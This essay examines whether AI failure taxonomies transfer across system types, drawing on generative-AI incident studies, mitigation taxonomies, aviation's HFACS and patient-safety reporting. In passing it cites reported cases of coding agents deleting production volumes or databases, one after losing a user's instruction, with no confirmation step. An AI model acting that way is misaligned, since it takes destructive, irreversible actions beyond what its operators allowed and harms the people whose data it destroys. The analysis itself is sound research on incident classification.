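Raji and colleagues built the list of failures in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* from 283 incidents that happened before the release of ChatGPT. The list has four categories: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication, such as overstating what a product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the list in its discussion of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. Its writers evidently thought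 the categories still applied, but reproducing them doesn't test whether they fit the failures of these newer systems.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, came much closer to testing whether categories built on some systems fit others. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC collections and kept the 499 incidents in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. They started with Raji and colleagues' list and used a separate taxonomy of causes to think of other possible failure modes. Two coders trained on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion. They revised the list as they went and ended with 14 failure modes.

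| Group | Failure modes, with number of incidents | Incidents in group |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Problems with data collection and use (86); poor training data (25); resource demands (3) | 112 |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination (56); breach of contextual norms (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failed safety guardrails (13); failure of common sense (2) | 118 |
| Release | Unanticipated use (6); unclear capabilities or limits (3) | 9 |
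| Use | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23); contested use (7) | 301 |

Li and colleagues split "implementation failures" into hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), failure of common sense, and breach of contextual norms (producing gibberish, for example). The old category still covered these incidents but was too broad to be useful. Li and colleagues added the modes in the last group because so many incidents depended on what a user had done. These modes did not fit the old list, which concerned engineering.

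At most 239 incidents (112 + 118 + 9) can have a mode from the first three groups. If every incident received at least one mode, the other 260 or more have only use-related modes, so the older list would have had no suitable mode for at least 52% of the new incidents.

Part of the gap comes from asking a broader question about incidents, and would have appeared even without generative AI. Raji and colleagues deliberately looked for products that didn't work, whereas a program that makes a convincing fake video of a politician works very well. Fraudsters were already imitating executives' voices in 2019, and Li and colleagues include such early cases.

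The old list's "impossible tasks" category is also missing from the 14 modes in the new one. Li and colleagues left out of the paper any mode in their codebook that they never applied, so readers can't tell from the paper whether "impossible tasks" had no cases or disappeared when the list was rewritten. They published the codebook and the coded incidents, so someone could check. It would help if researchers who borrow a taxonomy listed its empty categories, since these are also evidence about fit.

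The borrowed categories of harm needed less work. Li and colleagues combined two earlier harm taxonomies, filled in a privacy category from Lee and colleagues, and ended with 41 harms. Only one, "overburdening ecosystems", had no precedent in the taxonomies they reviewed. It covers cases such as magazines that closed their submission pages after a flood of machine-written stories. This difference makes sense because a new technology can fail in new ways but still cause familiar harms, such as loss of money, privacy or reputation.

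### How the frequencies changed

The frequencies carried over less well than the categories. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, and that malicious use was the most common failure mode. They compare their results with a 2024 analysis by Velázquez and others of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which most incidents harmed the person using the system and most harm wasn't malicious.

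Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI causes harm differently than older systems do. They may be right, and they cite a study of speech generators that also found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user. But the two incident studies also differ in method. Velázquez and others used language models to sort incidents, while Li and colleagues did so by hand, and the teams selected different incidents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the press may over-report deepfakes because they are sensational.

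Even within the 499 incidents, the frequency of each failure varied with the type of output. Hallucination was prevalent in systems that produce text, and malicious use was the most common failure for every other kind of output. The overall ranking would therefore reflect the risks of an image generator fairly well, but not those of a legal chatbot.

Only three of the 499 incidents involved a system that produced code, so Li and colleagues counted code as text. Their paper came out in 2025, the same year that agents from Replit, Google and Amazon reportedly caused the damage described earlier. A coder applying the 14 modes to PocketOS might choose "failure of common sense" for the agent's decision to delete a volume, or "failed safety guardrails" because the agent didn't stop itself. Neither mode covers what the token allowed or where the backups were. The list describes generative AI well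 as a source of text and pictures, but the data included hardly any agents that act on other systems.

### Responses that a borrowed taxonomy lacked

MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk is based on documents rather than incidents. It sorts 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks into 23 subcategories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* added nine more subcategories from news reports, and these received the 37% to 42% of labels mentioned earlier.

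These figures understate how complete the borrowed taxonomy was. The researchers distinguish additions that cover something new from additions that only subdivide an existing category. "Incident investigation" was the most common label in all three collections, but the MIT taxonomy already had subcategories for responding to incidents and for testing and auditing. "Training and supportive measures" also separates out measures the taxonomy already covered. Without these two, the share of labels in added subcategories falls to 21% for the AIID, 25% for AIAAIC and 29% for the OECD monitor. The new category for restricting or withdrawing a system after an incident is mostly a subdivision too, so the share for new kinds of response is even lower.

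The remaining additions cover lawsuits and regulators' orders, compensation and market restrictions, and denial. MIT's taxonomy had no place for them because it lists precautions an organization can plan, which don't include being sued. Journalists also report lawsuits more readily than quiet repairs, which raises the share of labels in these categories. So 37% to 42% isn't a general estimate of how much a taxonomy will miss when applied to new material.

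The researchers let the model that assigned the labels answer "other" when the categories fit poorly. It gave "other" as the only label for 67 of 6,893 records, or about 1%. This is reassuring, and few of the failure taxonomies have a comparable figure. But the model labeled all the responses in a record together, with up to five labels. If a company did four familiar things and one strange one, the record would probably get four ordinary labels and the strange response would go unnoticed.

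They also tested the extended taxonomy on 50 articles about failures of language models and other generative AI that they hadn't used to build it, and needed no new categories. By the formula for samples that turn up nothing new, up to about 6% of similar articles could still need another category. The articles weren't a random sample, and some described incidents already in the three collections, so the researchers reasonably call the result supportive rather than conclusive.

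Low agreement between coders may also hint that a borrowed category is hard to apply to a different kind of text, even if it was clear in its original setting. Two people labeled 300 of the records, and their kappa was 0.76 overall but only 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections", a subcategory borrowed from MIT. Such protections are a normal part of corporate governance, but news stories rarely describe them, so the coders had little evidence to use.

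### Categories that depend on techniques

Some taxonomies go out of date because their categories refer to how a system was built. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a taxonomy of techniques that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Its makers could keep revising it, but then analysts couldn't compare this year's counts with those from five years ago.

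A category can also fit so many newer systems that it no longer distinguishes between them, as a tag in the AIID's GMF taxonomy shows. Pittaras and McGregor chose general terms so that each would apply widely, for example "clustering" rather than the name of one clustering method. They also let annotators add new tags. One of their tags for methods, "transformer neural network", separated some systems from others in 2022, but it would now apply to nearly every chatbot and coding agent in the news.

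GMF's procedure, like its tags, becomes less useful as AI systems change, because annotators infer causes partly from earlier incidents with the same goal. They have many earlier incidents to draw on for a face-recognition error, but for the first agent that deleted everything in a user's inbox they would have had none, or only incidents involving spam filters, which fail for other reasons. Expert inference from past cases therefore works worst on new kinds of system, where people need it most.

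Categories based on a system's goal should last longer. Translation was a goal before transformers and remains one, so an analyst could still use it to compare incidents ten years apart. Categories based on what people could see, stop or undo should also last longer, but they leave out the mechanism that an engineer would have to repair.

### The case for a product's own list

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist, teach a popular course on evaluating AI products, in which they advise teams to develop their own failure categories instead of starting with someone else's. They recommend that someone who knows the product read about 100 of its traces, write free notes on what went wrong (open coding), group the notes into failure modes (axial coding), count them, and continue until new traces add nothing new. They distrust ready-made scores for qualities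 like "helpfulness" or "hallucination", but accept that these can help find traces worth reading.

One of Husain's examples is an assistant for apartment buildings that mishandled dates when people asked for a viewing "two weeks from now". In a general taxonomy, this failure would be an incorrect output. From their own label, the team can see what to fix and quickly write a test for it.

Some published failure categories are specific to one kind of system. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) studies failures caused by skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. It sorts 125 failures into four categories. In 86 failures, the fault was in how the skill carried out its task, and another 24 were "artifact misplacement". Only two were "applicability mismatches", in which the skill's description led the agent to use it for a task it didn't suit.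 People who write skills can act on these categories directly. The categories are of little use for a system without skills, but the researchers would have gained nothing by making them vaguer.

The categories in Lu and colleagues' codebooks, which language models wrote, depended more on the dataset than on which model did the coding. This also suggests that much of a failure is specific to the task.

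The most serious objection to this advice is that a team that follows it can learn only from failures it has already had. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example. The deletion of a production database is much rarer than that, and a company would rather learn about that risk from Crane's post than from its own traces. General lists are also needed to count failures across companies, because a regulator can't add one team's "date errors" to another's "wrong viewing time" without a common category.

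A single expert reader will also have blind spots. An engineer reading traces may never ask what happened to people who don't appear in them, and a list of failure categories from another field can prompt that question.

*fAIlureNotes* (2023), a tool for designers who work with computer vision, sensibly combines general and local categories. It offers a general list of ways a vision system can fail, at the stage of input, observation or response, as a reminder of what is possible, but designers have to select the ones that matter and work out what each would mean in their product. A team can use MAST or the 12 modes in the same way if it codes its own traces first and consults the list afterwards, so that the borrowed names don't determine what it notices.

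### Aviation's four levels of causes

Aviation researchers have reused categories across settings for longer than AI researchers have. Ezell and colleagues explain that aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the causes of an incident into four levels.

| Level | Example from aviation | Possible counterpart in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational influences | An airline's procedures | Amazon's reported practice of giving AI tools their operators' permissions |
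| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor plans an unsuitable flight | No second engineer has to approve Kiro's change |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Bad weather, a tired crew | Yue's instruction drops out of the agent's memory |
| Unsafe acts | A pilot's slip or poor decision | The Cursor agent deletes a volume |

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for the US military. They took its basic structure from the psychologist James Reason, who saw accidents as the result of failures at several levels of an organization, and used naval accident reports to work out the categories within each level. Most taxonomies of AI failure also combine a borrowed overall structure with categories shaped by incidents.

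In 2001, Wiegmann and Shappell applied their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to 119 commercial aviation accidents. Every human cause fitted one of its categories, and agreement between coders was good, with a kappa of about 0.7. Railway researchers later kept the system's four levels but added a fifth for outside factors such as regulation, and a study of Australian mines made a similar change. The upper structure therefore carried over well, but both industries had to extend it to cover influences from outside the organization.

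The evidence on reliability is mixed. Olsen and Shorrock tested a version of HFACS at an Australian military air-traffic control unit in 2010 and found low agreement between coders on both the detailed labels and the broader categories. A 2015 review judged most published results acceptable, but two of its three authors were Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS. Agreement may well depend on who does the coding, and a system that trained researchers apply consistently can give inconsistent results when staff have to fill in a form between shifts.

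Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objected in 2003 that classifying errors removes them from the situation that produced them. A label such as "decision error" may be correct without explaining why the decision seemed reasonable to the pilot at the time. The same label would be correct for the Cursor agent but would leave out the token, the missing confirmation step and the shared volume.

AI researchers have also drawn on HFACS directly. *fAIlureNotes* drew on it and several other taxonomies of human error, then checked its own list by applying it to a range of vision tasks. Ezell and colleagues borrowed HFACS's idea of a chain of causes but replaced its levels with their own. They expect the most common system factors to change over time and suggest letting investigators record new ones.

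That caution is justified because AI models change faster than pilots do. Pilots at different airlines, or in different decades, get tired and misread instruments in much the same way, so aviation's categories of human error continued to apply, but a new AI model can lose an old weakness in a few months. The upper levels of HFACS describe organizations, which change more slowly, so researchers can probably borrow those levels with the least risk.

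### Free text in patient safety

Hospitals have more experience with free text. From 2003, staff in England and Wales sent millions of incident reports to a national system. For each report, they chose a category from a list and described the event in their own words. The fixed categories made incidents easy to count but often explained little, so researchers went back to the descriptions. Andrew Carson-Stevens and colleagues coded more than 13,000 reports from general practice, recording what had happened, what had contributed to it and how badly the patient was harmed. They added codes when the existing ones didn't fit, but kept the scheme compatible with an international classification from the World Health Organization. Analysts could then compare countries using the broader categories and still keep the local detail.

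Collecting and sorting incident reports can take effort away from understanding them. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, argued in 2016 that healthcare had copied aviation in gathering reports but did too little to investigate them. Public collections of AI incidents could easily develop the same problem now that a language model can label thousands of records overnight.

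One of the most useful categories in patient safety covers a single mistake, injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spine. The drug is safe to inject into a vein, but a spinal injection is almost always fatal. Doctors in several countries made this mistake, often when a patient was due to receive another drug by spinal injection the same day. The broader category "medication error" would have covered all these deaths without suggesting a remedy. The narrow category led to vincristine being supplied in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe, because a bag is hard to connect to a spinal needle.

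This category carried over from one hospital to another without becoming more abstract, because the hospitals used the same drug and syringes. Some categories of AI failure should carry over for the same reason. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume had little in common with PocketOS except the hosting company and the command, but the same 48-hour undo period would have protected both.
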